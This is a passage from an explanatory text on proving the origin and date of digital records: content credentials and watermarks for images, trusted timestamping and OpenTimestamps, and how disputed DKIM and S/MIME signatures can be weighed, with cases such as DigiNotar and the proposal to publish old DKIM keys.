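The fingerprint makes no difference to the first two rows, because all 20 high-confidence results depend on an exact match between the file and a signed hash, and a fingerprint gives only an approximate match. The watermark helps only by finding a lost credential. If a messaging app has compressed the picture, the hash no longer matches, and the result drops to low confidence even though nobody tampered with it.

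High confidence also means only that the file is the one the signer signed and that the signer's statements are unaltered. Young and colleagues vouch for the statements themselves only when Microsoft both generated and signed the media in its own secure data centres. They write that high-confidence results "aren't feasible" for a conventional camera that signs offline, because its owner may be able to interfere with it. They thought phones came closer to a solution because Android and iOS can report whether somebody has tampered with the system, but Buchanan's forgery seven months later was on Android.

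The method works best for AI-generated pictures from a company that signs them. It would help the mayor if such a service generated the whole envelope picture, but it is poorly suited to a real photograph that somebody altered. An altered copy can't match the original's hash, so the best available result is the third row of the table, where a watermark leads to a credential for a different version of the picture. Young and colleagues recommend that public checkers show only high-confidence results, to avoid misleading people. That would hide this low-confidence result, which is the one that would lead the mayor to the original. The researchers also suggest that companies give forensic investigators access to these weaker signals, and the mayor's examiner should ask for it.

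### Making a genuine picture look synthetic

Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, in which an accurate signal misleads people. In their main example, someone uses AI to make a trivial edit to an authentic photograph, and the credential accurately records the edit. A checker that reads only the watermark may then publicly label the picture as AI-generated, making a real event look invented.

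A guilty mayor might use this trick, so an "AI" label on the envelope picture should prompt a check of what the AI changed. Young and colleagues want checkers to show the edited region and, where possible, a small image of the original. The credential supports the mayor if the edited region contains the envelope, but if the region contains only sky, the mayor still has to explain the cash.

Conversely, an attacker can pass off an AI image as a photograph by attaching a stolen certificate and a "captured with a camera" statement. A good checker can warn people only after someone has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers has been updated.

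Most cameras record the time in ordinary metadata that anyone can edit, and some programs display this unsigned date much like a signed one. Young and colleagues fear that California's law could make this more common, because it requires platforms to show provenance data that follows any widely adopted standard, and some of those standards involve no signature. A person who disowns a picture should ask whether the displayed date came from the signed credential or the unsigned metadata.

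### When the credential and the watermark disagree

A fake with a false credential may still contain its generator's watermark. Nemecek and colleagues tested whether the watermark would reveal that such images were AI-generated. They made 500 images with an AI generator, added an invisible 256-bit watermark to each, and signed them with valid credentials that described only a human edit. C2PA's specification did not require the signer to mention AI.

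Each image passed both checks separately. The credential was valid, and the detector recovered an average of 99.9% of the watermark's bits. The public checker at Content Credentials Verify reads only credentials, so it labeled a sample image AI-generated when the team attached an accurate credential and human-edited when they attached the misleading one.

In the laboratory, a simple rule that compared the two signals sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including copies that the team had compressed, cropped or degraded to imitate a screenshot. The rule flagged any picture that had an AI watermark and a valid credential with no AI disclosure. The watermark detector raised no false alarms on 500 unmarked images, which puts its false-alarm rate below about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. If every fake contained the watermark, finding it would have a likelihood ratio of at least 160.

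Real cases will be harder because the researchers chose the watermark themselves and knew which code to look for. The mayor's examiner may not know which generator to suspect or have access to its detector. A weaker watermark might not survive, leaving no watermark to contradict the false credential. The misleading credentials also used a home-made certificate, and the checker flagged the issuer as unknown.

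A contradiction between two signals does not by itself show which one is wrong. Young and colleagues warn that someone who learns how a watermark works can add it to a genuine photograph. If the envelope picture carried both a camera credential and an AI watermark, the mayor would have good grounds to demand the photographer's other files from that day. If the photographer could not produce them, there would be serious doubt about the picture.

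### How C2PA and its members have responded

None of these tests broke the cryptography. Golaszewski and colleagues call it "battle tested" and blame the way C2PA's specification combines its components. Nemecek and colleagues did not need a stolen key, and Horshack's pug image carried a mathematically correct signature from a real Nikon certificate. A mismatch between a file and its signed hash is therefore still reliable evidence that the signed part has changed, though the change may be innocent.

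C2PA does not seem to have published a direct reply to the April study. Its security guidance describes a more modest aim than some of C2PA's promoters do. The design should prevent unauthorised tampering with a file or its credential, but it does not protect against someone removing the credential.

Golaszewski and colleagues report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, had already adopted some of their suggestions before the study appeared, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. According to Young and colleagues, version 2.3 also allows a certificate to reflect how secure the signing device was, so a checker could treat a well-protected camera differently from an ordinary laptop. C2PA had not yet decided how checkers should show this to the public. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers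 of c2patool, a free checking program, to make it look for revoked certificates by default.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence. This advice is sound when an accuser's only proof that the mayor took the money is a camera's signature, but it is too cautious when the accuser's own file has a valid credential from an AI generator. The known flaws mostly help people pass off fakes or discredit genuine pictures, and an accuser has no reason to discredit their own photograph.

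Sony, which co-chairs C2PA, has its own service, *Camera Authenticity Solution*, that can check whether the camera faced a three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, the service covers only still photographs. If the envelope picture came from a Sony camera that supports the service, the mayor should ask for the result of this check.

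## Proving when a record existed

Content credentials need a camera or program that supports them, but anyone can get a trusted timestamp for any file. Suppose an engineer finishes a report on March 3 warning that a footbridge's bolts are badly corroded, and she timestamps the file that afternoon. In May the bridge partly collapses. In June its owner produces a different version, dated March 1, that says the bolts are sound. The engineer says she never wrote it.

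### How an authority timestamps a file

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out the standard procedure in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, also known as RFC 3161. It has four steps:

1. The engineer's software computes the hash of the report.
2. It sends the hash, but not the report, to a timestamping authority.
3. The authority adds the time from a reliable clock and a serial number, then signs the result with a key that it uses only for timestamps. The signed result is the token.
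4. The engineer's software checks the signature, the hash and the time, and she keeps the token with the report.

In June an examiner can hash the report again, compare the result with the hash in the token, and verify the authority's signature.

The token proves that this exact file existed no later than the stated time. It doesn't show who wrote the file, because the standard forbids the authority from naming the requester in the token. It also doesn't show whether the contents are true, because the authority receives only a hash, or whether other versions existed, or how old the file already was. A letter from 1998 can get a timestamp today. A genuine file can also get a second, later timestamp at any time, which is how researchers could replace the timestamp on a C2PA image.

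People can timestamp a signature as well as a file, so Trivedi could have protected the emails he signed before his laptop was stolen.

### Checking on the authority

This procedure doesn't stop a dishonest authority from signing a token with a false time. Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed a remedy in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, ten years before the standard appeared. Their timestamping service links each certificate to the ones before and after it.

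Suppose the engineer's request is number 500. Her certificate includes details of request 499, and certificate 501 will include the hash of her report. The service also tells her who made request 501. If the bridge's owner suspects that she and the service invented her certificate in May, he can ask that client for certificate 501 and look for her hash in it. He can then check certificate 502, and so on. To backdate a request to March, the service would have to change certificates that other people have held since then. Haber and Stornetta acknowledge one remaining way to cheat, fabricating a chain so long that the challenger gives up.

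The scheme only works if enough clients keep their certificates. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, reduced this dependence by combining many hashes into one. Their service joins the documents' hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single hash remains. Changing any document would change this final hash. To prove that her report contributed to it, the engineer needs only the report and the hash that the service joined with hers at each step, which comes to 20 hashes for about a million documents.

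The service can then publish the final hash where nobody can change it without being noticed. Bayer and colleagues suggested a daily newspaper advertisement, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. The company Surety has used the linked scheme since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), which includes 2018 photographs of Haber holding a New York Times with the current hash circled in red.

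### Using Bitcoin instead of a newspaper

Bitcoin, the digital currency, has a public ledger that computers around the world copy. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions to the ledger. Each block includes a time and a hash that depends on every transaction in the block. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, built a free service called OpenTimestamps that uses the ledger much as Surety uses the newspaper.

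The engineer's software sends the hash of her report to OpenTimestamps servers, which combine it with the other hashes that arrive in the same second. A "calendar" server then puts a hash that depends on hers in a Bitcoin transaction, usually within a few hours. She can then download a proof that lists every step from her file to the Bitcoin block containing that transaction. Until she does, she depends on the calendar server to keep running, so the software uses two by default. An examiner can check the complete proof with only her file and a copy of the Bitcoin ledger.

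One transaction can cover any number of files. Todd used the service to timestamp all 750 million files in the Internet Archive, a public library of web pages and other media, as reported in Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*. Dozens of companies use OpenTimestamps, according to slides from the technology conference SFSCON (2025).

Todd expects the time on a Bitcoin block to be accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. His separate analysis, *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps* (2016), considers miners who deliberately backdate their blocks. His cautious rule is to take the latest time in several consecutive blocks and add two hours. Even if dishonest miners had half of Bitcoin's computing power, there would be a 99.9% chance that an honest miner had produced at least one of ten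 blocks.

Tom Harding objected on the developers' mailing list that such miners could build a rival chain of blocks. Todd conceded that the calculation assumes they won't give up income to build one, but pointed out that a checker with an up-to-date copy of the main chain would reject the rival blocks. An error of a day makes no difference in a dispute over whether a report existed in March or only in May.

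The methods differ mainly in who could create a false early date:

| Method | Who could backdate a file | What an examiner needs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed token | The authority, or a thief with its key | The authority's certificate and revocation record | About a second |
| Linked certificates | The service, with a long enough fake chain | Other clients' certificates | The gap between neighbouring requests |
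| Hash in a newspaper | Someone who could replace the archived copies | The newspaper and the list of joining hashes | A day |
| OpenTimestamps | Miners with more than half of Bitcoin's computing power | The proof and the Bitcoin ledger | Hours to a day |

A signed token is probably the easiest to explain to a judge, because a named organisation vouches for it and European law presumes that the time on some of these tokens is correct. The engineer can also get both a signed token and an OpenTimestamps proof. Anyone who accused her of backdating the report would then have to explain how two unrelated systems gave the same false date.

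### Why the earliest date is harder to prove

A kidnapper who photographs a hostage with today's newspaper proves that the photograph was taken no earlier than today. Benaloh and de Mare (1992) point out in *Efficient Broadcast Time-Stamping* that a photograph of a hostage with the Magna Carta is not compelling evidence that the photograph was taken in 1215. Old information stays available, so only something new and unpredictable can show that a record is recent.

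Bayer and colleagues give the general rule that a document can be shown to come after a certain moment if it includes something nobody could have predicted before then. It can be shown to come before a certain moment if it is used to cause an event that other people can observe, such as the publication of its hash. If the engineer had copied the hash of the newest Bitcoin block into her report at noon on March 3 and timestamped the file at 3 p.m., she could have shown that the finished file dated from those three hours. Apple's Reference Image sets an earliest and latest time for a photograph in the same way.

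The unpredictable detail dates only the finished file, so the engineer could have written the text in January and added the Bitcoin hash in March. Haber and Stornetta described a solution for records that a system creates as events happen. For example, a telephone exchange could require information from each call before connecting the next, which would establish when the call itself took place.

The engineer would most like to prove that the March 1 version did not exist until June. A timestamp can't show that, and a forger has no reason to put June's news into a report dated March. She has to hope for a slip like the one in the supposed Epstein email, which contained a domain that nobody registered until 2019. If the owner's version is genuine, a timestamp from early March would have shown that it existed before the collapse. Without one, the only evidence of its age is the typed date, which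 anyone could have added in June.

### What the March 3 timestamp adds

The timestamp excludes some of the stories that the owner might tell, but not all of them:

| The owner's claim | Excluded? |
|---|---|
| The engineer wrote the warning after the collapse | Yes |
| She wrote a mild warning in March and strengthened it after the collapse | Yes |
| She called the bolts sound on March 1, then changed her mind | No |
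| She wrote both versions and sent only the favourable one | No |

The third claim is the owner's best reply, because a report from March 1 could easily have existed alongside a different one from March 3. But he can be asked to support it. An engineer who reversed her opinion within two days would probably have had a reason, such as a second visit or a laboratory result, and that would have left records. To answer the fourth claim, the engineer needs evidence that she sent the warning, such as the owner's reply to it.

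The weight of a missing timestamp also depends on how often she timestamps her reports. Suppose that 95% of the reports she issues have a timestamp from the day she finished them, and that nobody could obtain a March timestamp in June. By the formula for a missing signature, the lack of a timestamp on the owner's version then has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises a 50% probability of forgery to 95%. If the owner says his version was a draft, the calculation should instead use the share of her drafts that have timestamps, which may be close to zero.

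### The objection that anyone can timestamp both versions

The owner's lawyer could also suggest that the engineer timestamped both a warning and an all-clear on March 3, then revealed whichever suited her after the collapse. Todd raises this problem with the example of a colleague who denies having written something in a chat the year before. Anyone who knew at the time which words would matter could have "timestamped two conflicting IRC logs" (records of an online chat). A second timestamp from OpenTimestamps is free. Since a standard token doesn't name the requester, an investigator can't use the tokens to look for others that the engineer obtained.

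Haber and Stornetta answer that people often can't know in advance what they will need to change. They call such records "tamper-unpredictable". A company that handles many documents a day doesn't know which few will later prove incriminating. If it timestamps each one right away, it will find out too late to alter them. A forger would also need more than a million versions to prepare for every combination of just 20 yes-or-no details. Todd applies similar reasoning to archived web pages. A timestamp made well before a lawsuit greatly narrows the list of people who might have tampered with the page, because few would have had a reason to do so that early.

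This answer works well for details that nobody expected to matter, but it doesn't help the engineer much, because the main question in March was whether the bolts were sound, and two versions would have covered both possibilities. Her better argument is about motive, since the owner would have to explain why she would have prepared for a dispute two months before the bridge failed.

Haber and Stornetta also describe a practice that could expose a second version. A company adds the hash of every document to a daily log and timestamps the log each evening. If the log for March 3 lists 14 hashes, an examiner can ask for the 14 files, and any second report on the same bridge should be among them. A hash with no matching file would suggest that somebody destroyed a document. For records such as laboratory notebooks, where the exact order matters, Bayer and colleagues recommend linking each entry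 to the next.

However, a dishonest company could keep two logs and timestamp both. The log is convincing only if someone outside the company, such as an auditor, knew in March which one was real. Todd makes a related point about using timestamps to record land ownership. An owner could sell the same plot twice and timestamp both sales. Bitcoin prevents people from spending the same coin twice because its users agree on a single ledger of transactions, but a timestamp alone does not provide that agreement.

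### When timestamps expire or an authority fails

A lawsuit over the bridge might last for years, and the evidence of when a record existed can weaken in that time. Haber and Stornetta note that if someone breaks a hash function, every timestamp that relied on it comes into question. By contrast, payments that a bank has already made stay valid even if someone later breaks the bank's system.

The solution is to renew the timestamp while the old method is still sound. Suppose that in 2035 experts begin to doubt the hash function behind the engineer's token. She gets a new timestamp, made with a stronger function, that covers both the report and the old token. Since nobody could have faked the old token by then, the two together prove that the report existed on March 3. If she waits until someone has broken the old function, the new timestamp proves only that the report existed when she got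 that timestamp.

The new timestamp has to cover the report as well as the old token. Haber and Stornetta originally advised renewing the token alone, and Bayer and colleagues corrected the mistake a year later. Once people can find two files with the same hash, someone could present a different file with the old token, and a new timestamp that covers only the token would not reveal the switch.

The IETF's *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, published in 2007 as RFC 4998, gives archives a common format for storing these renewals. Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, which documents a program that implements the standard, describes two kinds of renewal. One adds a new timestamp to the existing chain, and the other starts a new chain when the hash function weakens.

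The authority may also close. If its key has not been compromised, it is supposed to revoke its certificate and give the reason, and its earlier tokens then stay valid. But Adams and colleagues specify that if the revocation notice gives no reason, checkers must treat every token signed with that key as invalid. The engineer could therefore lose good evidence because the authority left out the reason.

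A stolen key is worse, because the thief can sign tokens with any date. No token made with that key can then be trusted by itself, including the engineer's genuine one. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority's log of the tokens it issued may show which are genuine, and that a second token from a different authority would support the date independently. The engineer would have to get that second token in advance.

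### Guatemala's timestamped tally sheets

Timestamps became part of a dispute about fraud in Guatemala's 2023 presidential election. Each polling station recorded its votes on a tally sheet, and the electoral authority published scans of the sheets online. Simple Proof, a Guatemalan company, timestamped the scans with OpenTimestamps, and anyone could download a scan and check its timestamp.

After the first round on June 25, nine parties went to court over the count. Observers from the Organization of American States reported that preserving the sheets on a blockchain and letting the public download them "helped refute queries raised by certain actors" (OAS (2023)). The observers didn't specify which queries, and they never received the technical documents they had requested about the results system, so their praise isn't based on a full audit.

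Bernardo Arévalo won the run-off on August 20. Bitcoin Magazine's *How the Bitcoin Blockchain Is Fighting Fraud In Guatemala’s Presidential Elections* reports that the losing party, UNE, then posted a screenshot of a tally sheet whose timestamp seemed to come from before the polls closed. A genuine tally can't exist before the count, so if the time had been right, it would have been strong evidence against the sheet. But the screenshot showed the time in a different time zone, which put it an hour out, and a citizen posted the correct time.

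If the displayed time came from a Bitcoin block, UNE's argument was weak even without the time-zone error, because a gap of less than an hour is well within Bitcoin's margin. Bitcoin Magazine suggests that unusually late timestamps could also reveal fraud, since scanning and timestamping a sheet should arguably take no more than an hour after voting ends. That test would be unreliable. According to the OAS, the results system had processed only 53.9% of the sheets one hour after the polls closed in the run-off, so the test would have cast suspicion on nearly half the country's polling stations.

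None of these accounts describes anyone exposing a doctored tally sheet by comparing it with a timestamped original, but there was an obvious risk that someone would need to. *Preserving Elections in Guatemala* (Azpuru and Pinto, 2025), a study for the democracy organisation International IDEA, reports that on September 29 prosecutors seized 160 boxes containing about 125,000 first-round records. If an altered tally sheet had later emerged from those boxes, anyone could have compared it with the June scan, and the timestamp would have shown that the scan was made before the seizure.

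The sheets had protections besides timestamps. Azpuru and Pinto describe polling-station volunteers who posted photographs of their own copies, which matched the official results, and a citizens' project that checked every published sheet. A doctored sheet would have contradicted the volunteers' copies even if nobody had timestamped the originals.

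## When the signature is valid but the named person denies the record

Suppose that Munshani's email had carried a valid DKIM signature from terago.example, and that Trivedi still swore he had never sent it. The check would show that Terago's key signed those exact bytes. Trivedi would need to explain how that happened without him, and each possible explanation leaves different traces:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
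|---|---|
| Someone else used his account | A login from an unfamiliar device, or a password change he did not make |
| An insider at Terago sent or altered the email | Administrator activity in the server's logs, or a draft on Trivedi's laptop with different text |
| Someone else had the signing key | No trace of the email in complete server logs, a very short key, or other forgeries under the same key |
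| The email is genuine but comes from another context | A different address in the signed To line, or the rest of the original conversation |
| An authority certified the wrong person's key | A second certificate in his name, or one that the authority can't match to its own records |

The last explanation applies to S/MIME and content credentials but not to DKIM, which uses no certificates.

Someone who regrets an email can falsely claim a break-in, so a denial without any of these traces is weak. Terago's sending log is a good place to start. If the email left the server during a session in Trivedi's account, the question is who was using the account. If the log for that day is complete and doesn't list the email, somebody may have used the signing key outside Terago's normal mail system.

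### Someone else in the account

A mail server signs whatever a logged-in user sends, so an intruder with Trivedi's password would get the same signature as Trivedi. Login records are the best evidence of who sent the email. Suppose that 2% of Trivedi's own emails come from an internet address new to the account, because he sometimes travels, and that 80% of intruders' emails do. If the disputed email came from a new address, the likelihood ratio in favour of an intruder is 40, which would raise a 10% probability of a takeover, based on the other evidence, to 82%.

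News of a large breach is much weaker support for a denial. *KeyForge* notes that a 2013 breach compromised all 3 billion Yahoo accounts. This does little to support a Yahoo user who disowns an email, because it is equally true for users who did send the emails they disown.

Even a proven break-in doesn't show that the intruder wrote anything. According to the 2019 version of *KeyForge*, signature checks on the 2016 leaks, which included John Podesta's emails, directly contradicted some party officials who had disavowed messages. Someone who blames an intruder therefore needs evidence about the disputed email itself, such as a record of the session that sent it. And if Munshani replied and Trivedi answered him without objecting, an intruder would have had to write that answer too.

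### An insider at the domain

*KeyForge* points out that senders' mail programs usually don't sign email, so a mail server can change an outgoing message without the sender noticing. If a Terago administrator changed "1%" to "10%" before the server signed the email, the signature would fit the altered text. Every recipient would get the same version, so matching copies from several recipients would not count against Trivedi's account. He would need a copy that the administrator couldn't reach, such as a draft or backup on his own laptop.

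The paper gives no example of a provider doing this, and argues that a provider that did might soon lose its customers. That is a fair point about Gmail, whose staff would rarely have a reason to interfere in a stranger's contract. It is less convincing for a small company that runs its own server, because the administrator may work for one of the people in the dispute. An S/MIME or OpenPGP signature made on Trivedi's laptop would remove most of this risk, because the server wouldn't have his private key.

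### A stolen or weak key

A forger who has the signing key can sign a record without access to anyone's account. The key may be stolen, as in the example of Trivedi's laptop, or it may be so weak that an outsider can work it out from the public key.

*Ok Google* (2020), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes a case from 2012. Google and several other companies were signing their mail with weak 512-bit RSA keys, which have about 155 digits. Zachary Harris, a security researcher, noticed this and showed that rented computers could break such a key within hours. He forged emails from Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Google and other providers then moved to keys of 1,024 or 2,048 bits, which stopped the forgeries.

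But the old signatures are still in people's mailboxes. Anyone could now work out a 512-bit key from that period and sign a new email dated 2011, so an examiner who finds a valid signature on an old message should check the key's length. The rules for DKIM have required at least 1,024 bits since 2018. Clayton and colleagues keep that minimum in their draft of DKIM2, but they recommend 2,048 bits and let checking programs reject keys for being too short.

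A long key can also be weak if the device that made it was faulty. In August 2017 researchers told Estonia that a chip flaw affected about 750,000 of its national identity cards, which Estonians use to sign contracts and vote online. The chip made RSA keys with a hidden pattern, so an outsider could work out a card's private key without touching the card. The researchers estimated that this would cost roughly $20,000 to $40,000 per key at the length the cards used.

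Estonia closed its public directory of the cards' keys and suspended the affected certificates on November 3. Holders had until the end of March 2018 to replace their keys, which most could do from home. The authorities knew of no case of anyone misusing the flaw.

An Estonian who denied making a signature with one of these cards could have made a serious argument, even if the card had never left their wallet. The researchers published a test for whether a public key came from the faulty chip, but a positive result would prove only that forgery was possible. The cost of forgery made it an unlikely explanation for a disputed €200 invoice, though it could have been worth paying to forge the sale of a house.

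Key theft can harm people on both sides of a dispute. For instance, when Nikon cancelled its cameras' certificates in 2025, genuine photographs lost their proof of origin along with the fakes.

### A genuine message from another context

Sometimes the signature is valid and neither the key nor the account has been compromised, but someone has passed the message on in a way that changes what it seems to mean. If Trivedi wrote "Agreed, go ahead" to his assistant about a hotel booking, Munshani could present the email as an answer to his own demand for shares. Trivedi should then produce the rest of the conversation and point to the signed headers, which normally include the subject, date and recipient, rather than deny writing the email.

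In 2025, Nick Johnson, a security researcher, received an email from no-reply@google.com about a subpoena for the contents of his Google account. Paubox's *DKIM replay attacks weaponize email authentication against users* reports that the message had a valid DKIM signature from Google and passed DMARC, and that Gmail filed it with his real security alerts. Google's servers had signed and sent the original, but attackers had supplied the alarming text and then resent the email to people Google had not sent it to. The signature stayed valid because the attackers hadn't changed the signed parts, and DKIM doesn't cover the delivery address that mail servers use.

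Google told the consumer group Which? that it had shut down the mechanism behind the scam. The weakness in DKIM remains, so a message can carry a valid Google signature even though a stranger wrote its text. If a company disowns such an email, an examiner should compare the signed To line with the address of the mailbox that held the copy. A mismatch supports the company's denial, but mailing lists and blind copies also cause mismatches.

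DKIM2 would make this kind of re-sending easier to detect, because each signature would record the delivery address and every forwarder would have to sign. Under the draft by Clayton and colleagues, a message also fails the full check if any of its signatures is more than 14 days old when it arrives. Because this limit applies at delivery, an examiner could still check the signature years later with the right key, but would need reliable evidence of when the message arrived.

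### A certificate for the wrong person

With S/MIME, a forger could get the same result without Trivedi's key by persuading or forcing a certificate authority to issue a certificate in Trivedi's name for a key the forger holds. The forger's emails would then pass every check, including the one on the certificate.

The best-known case of false certificates happened at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. An intruder entered its network in June 2011 and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Somebody used that certificate to spy on the connections of about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but didn't tell the public. The news came out at the end of August, after a user in Iran reported a browser warning. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from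 their trust lists, the Dutch government took over its operations, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

Most of the false certificates were for websites, but DigiNotar also issued certificates that Dutch people used for legally binding signatures. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that the intruder had taken control of all the servers that issued certificates. Several of them, including the one for these personal signatures, contained serial numbers that matched no certificate in the official records. Fox-IT therefore couldn't rule out undiscovered false certificates.

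Someone who denied making a signature backed by a DigiNotar certificate could have asked for the certificate's serial number. If that number was missing from DigiNotar's records, the person would have had a strong case. The breach would have been a weak explanation if the records linked the number to an application with the person's own identity papers.

Browser makers have since pushed certificate authorities to list new website certificates in public logs, where the owner of a domain can look for certificates they didn't request. European law now requires authorities to report serious breaches within 24 hours. The public logs don't generally cover personal certificates for email and documents, so Trivedi would probably have to ask the authorities directly.

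DKIM has a similar weak point because checkers look up the key in the DNS. *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026) warns that an attacker who tampers with DNS responses could substitute a different key, and recommends that domains sign their DNS entries to prevent this. An examiner can check for substitution by comparing the key with copies in independent archives or with the key that verifies the domain's undisputed emails.

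### Signature date and compromise date

The theft of a key doesn't cast doubt on signatures that provably existed before it. If a trusted timestamp shows that a signature existed on the Sunday before Trivedi's laptop disappeared, the thief can't have made it. If the earliest evidence of the signature is from Tuesday or later, or there is no reliable date, nobody can tell from the timing whether Trivedi or the thief made it, even if Trivedi really signed years earlier.

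The timestamp has to cover the signature, not only the text. In June, a thief could sign a letter that Trivedi wrote and timestamped in January but never signed.

The important date is when the compromise began, which is usually before it was discovered. DigiNotar's intruder got in about ten weeks before the public found out. A signature from that period was suspect, even though no checking program would have flagged it at the time. An authority's revocation notice can include a separate date from which the authority believes the key was unsafe, and an examiner should look for that date as well as the date of the notice.

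However, the authority often learns that date from the key's owner, who may have a reason to lie. If Trivedi regretted a contract he signed on Friday, he could claim that the laptop disappeared on Thursday. An examiner should ask for independent evidence of when the theft happened, such as a police report, building records or the laptop's last connection to the office network.

The signing date also matters when a key is weak. The flawed Estonian cards were in use from October 2014, so in principle any signature from them was open to doubt. But Estonian digital signatures normally include outside confirmation of when the person signed. To forge a signature confirmed in 2015, someone would have had to discover the flaw two years before the researchers reported it, whereas a signature with no confirmed date could have been forged by anyone who read about the flaw later.

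The recipient's mail provider may supply the date of a DKIM signature, because the ARC signature it added when the message arrived remains valid even if somebody later steals the sender's DKIM key. The recipient's own note of the date would not be enough in a dispute with the sender.

### The proposal to publish old keys

Some cryptographers want mail providers to deliberately make old signatures lose their value as evidence. Green asks Google to replace its DKIM keys every few weeks and then publish the old private keys, so that anyone could forge an old Gmail message with a valid signature. Someone who stole a mailbox could then no longer use the signatures to prove that the emails in it were real.

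Green's main argument is that filtering spam requires a signature to be reliable for only a few hours or days. Jon Callas, one of DKIM's designers, has called the lasting proof these signatures provide an unintended flaw, and Green says that providers made it worse without discussion when they replaced their weak keys in 2012. Google used the same key from 2012 to 2016. Because people had saved the public half, an expert in 2020 verified a 2015 email from Hunter Biden's laptop.

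Green thinks this proof encourages crime. A blackmailer with a stolen mailbox can show a buyer or a newspaper that the contents are genuine without revealing who stole them or how. The best-known victims are politicians, but anyone whose password leaks faces the same risk. The programmer Ian Jackson, writing as diziet (2023) in *DKIM*, concedes that avoiding proof "sounds a bit like lying", but replies that the facts left in doubt are private and strangers have no right to verify them.

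Green adds that well-resourced attackers may already have stolen some of Google's old keys, since a company is unlikely to guard spam-filtering keys as closely as its most valuable secrets. Those attackers could forge old emails that everyone else would accept as genuine. Publishing the keys would end that advantage. Green reports no evidence of a theft.

Publishing an old signing key discredits a signature only if nobody can prove that the signature existed before the key was published. If a thief copies a signed email and timestamps it before then, the signature still counts as evidence, as Trivedi's Sunday signature did. Green accepts this but considers it a minor problem, because most thieves take an archive of old mail all at once. Publishing the old keys would protect everything in that archive except the mail from the last few weeks.

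### How delayed forgeability works

Green also helped design a system that would reduce those weeks to minutes. He, Michael Specter and Sunoo Park describe it in *KeyForge*. They argue that simply replacing DKIM keys more often would not work, because domains often change keys by hand, mistakes can stop a company's email, and other servers keep using saved copies of old DNS entries.

In their system, a domain keeps the same public key for two years. Its server uses the matching master key to derive a separate signing key for every quarter of an hour. Delivery works as follows:

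1. Trivedi sends an email at 10:05. The server allows 15 minutes for delivery, so it signs with the key for the period from 10:15 to 10:30.
2. The recipient's server checks the signature on arrival. Nobody outside Terago has the signing key yet, so a valid signature shows that the email came from Terago.
3. At 10:35, after five extra minutes in case some clocks are wrong, Terago's server publishes the key for that period.
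4. From then on, anyone can write an email in Trivedi's name and give it a valid signature for that period. No test can distinguish it from one that Terago's server signed.

The published key doesn't help anyone forge signatures for later periods, so the protection against spam remains.

Publishing 96 keys a day would soon become unwieldy. The designers therefore arrange the keys in a tree, in which a year's key generates the keys for its months, a month's key those for its days, and a day's key those for its quarter-hours. By 10:00 on March 10 of the first year, 6,568 quarter-hours have passed. The server can release the keys for all of them by publishing 51 keys: two for January and February, nine for the first days of March, and 40 for that morning.

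The team used Podesta's leaked emails to estimate how long delivery takes. Of 48,246 messages with usable times, 47,349, or 98%, arrived in under 12 minutes. An email that arrives after the server has published its key can't be verified, so publishing keys after only a short delay would leave some slower messages unverifiable. In tests on a laptop, the faster version of KeyForge signed messages more quickly than standard DKIM and took about 0.13 milliseconds to check one, so computing power is not the main obstacle.

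KeyForge relies on each domain to keep publishing its keys. The paper also describes TimeForge, which avoids this reliance by using a public clock that issues signed announcements of the time. A TimeForge signature proves that its maker had either the sender's signature or a later announcement from the clock. When the email arrives, the later announcement doesn't exist yet, so the signature must come from the sender. Once the clock has issued that announcement, anyone could have made the signature.

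Neither system protects against a thief who watches a mailbox and publishes each email immediately. To address this, the team proposes letting any user request a fake email with a valid signature, addressed only to that user. Spammers couldn't use these fakes to reach other people, but a thief with access to the mailbox could have requested any email in it, so the signatures wouldn't prove that the published emails were real.

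That feature would have changed the Massachusetts case. Munshani could have requested a signed email in Trivedi's name containing any promise he liked, and everyone would have known that he could, so a valid signature would have been no evidence against Trivedi. But an honest investor who had received a genuine promise would also have been unable to use the signature as evidence.

### What would be lost

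The strongest objection to publishing signing keys is that it removes evidence that could help people who are falsely accused. Suppose that 90% of a sender's genuine emails have valid signatures and only 1% of forgeries do. If an email is equally likely to be genuine or forged before anyone checks the signature, it has about a 1% chance of being forged if it is signed and a 91% chance if it is not. Once the provider publishes the key, forgers can sign as many fakes as they like. If they sign 90% of them, both chances become 50%, and the signature no longer helps anyone decide whether the email is genuine.

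Once the signing key is published, an accused person loses two kinds of evidence. They can no longer point out that the disputed email lacks a signature, and they can't use a signature to authenticate the original of an altered email, because the accuser can reply that anyone could have signed that "original" last week. This is a danger with leaks. The 2019 version of *KeyForge* mentions reports of thieves adding false material to stolen emails. With ordinary DKIM signatures, the victim might be able to show that the altered messages fail the check while the real ones pass, but a thief with the published key could sign both.

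Journalists would lose a quick way to check material from unknown sources. Green lists several news investigations that used DKIM, including one in 2018 in which the Associated Press verified leaked emails about a Russian lawyer who had met Donald Trump Jr. Courts would lose a check that doesn't depend on either side's honesty, and guilty people could more easily disown what they wrote.

Companies also have reasons to keep old mail verifiable. On the IETF's DKIM mailing list, Latimer objected to treating signatures as useful only for a short time. Latimer wrote that the standard sets no such limit, and that promptly removing old public keys would cause checks to fail on messages that company policy or industry rules require to stay verifiable. Publishing the private keys would be worse for these companies, because forgeries would pass the checks too.

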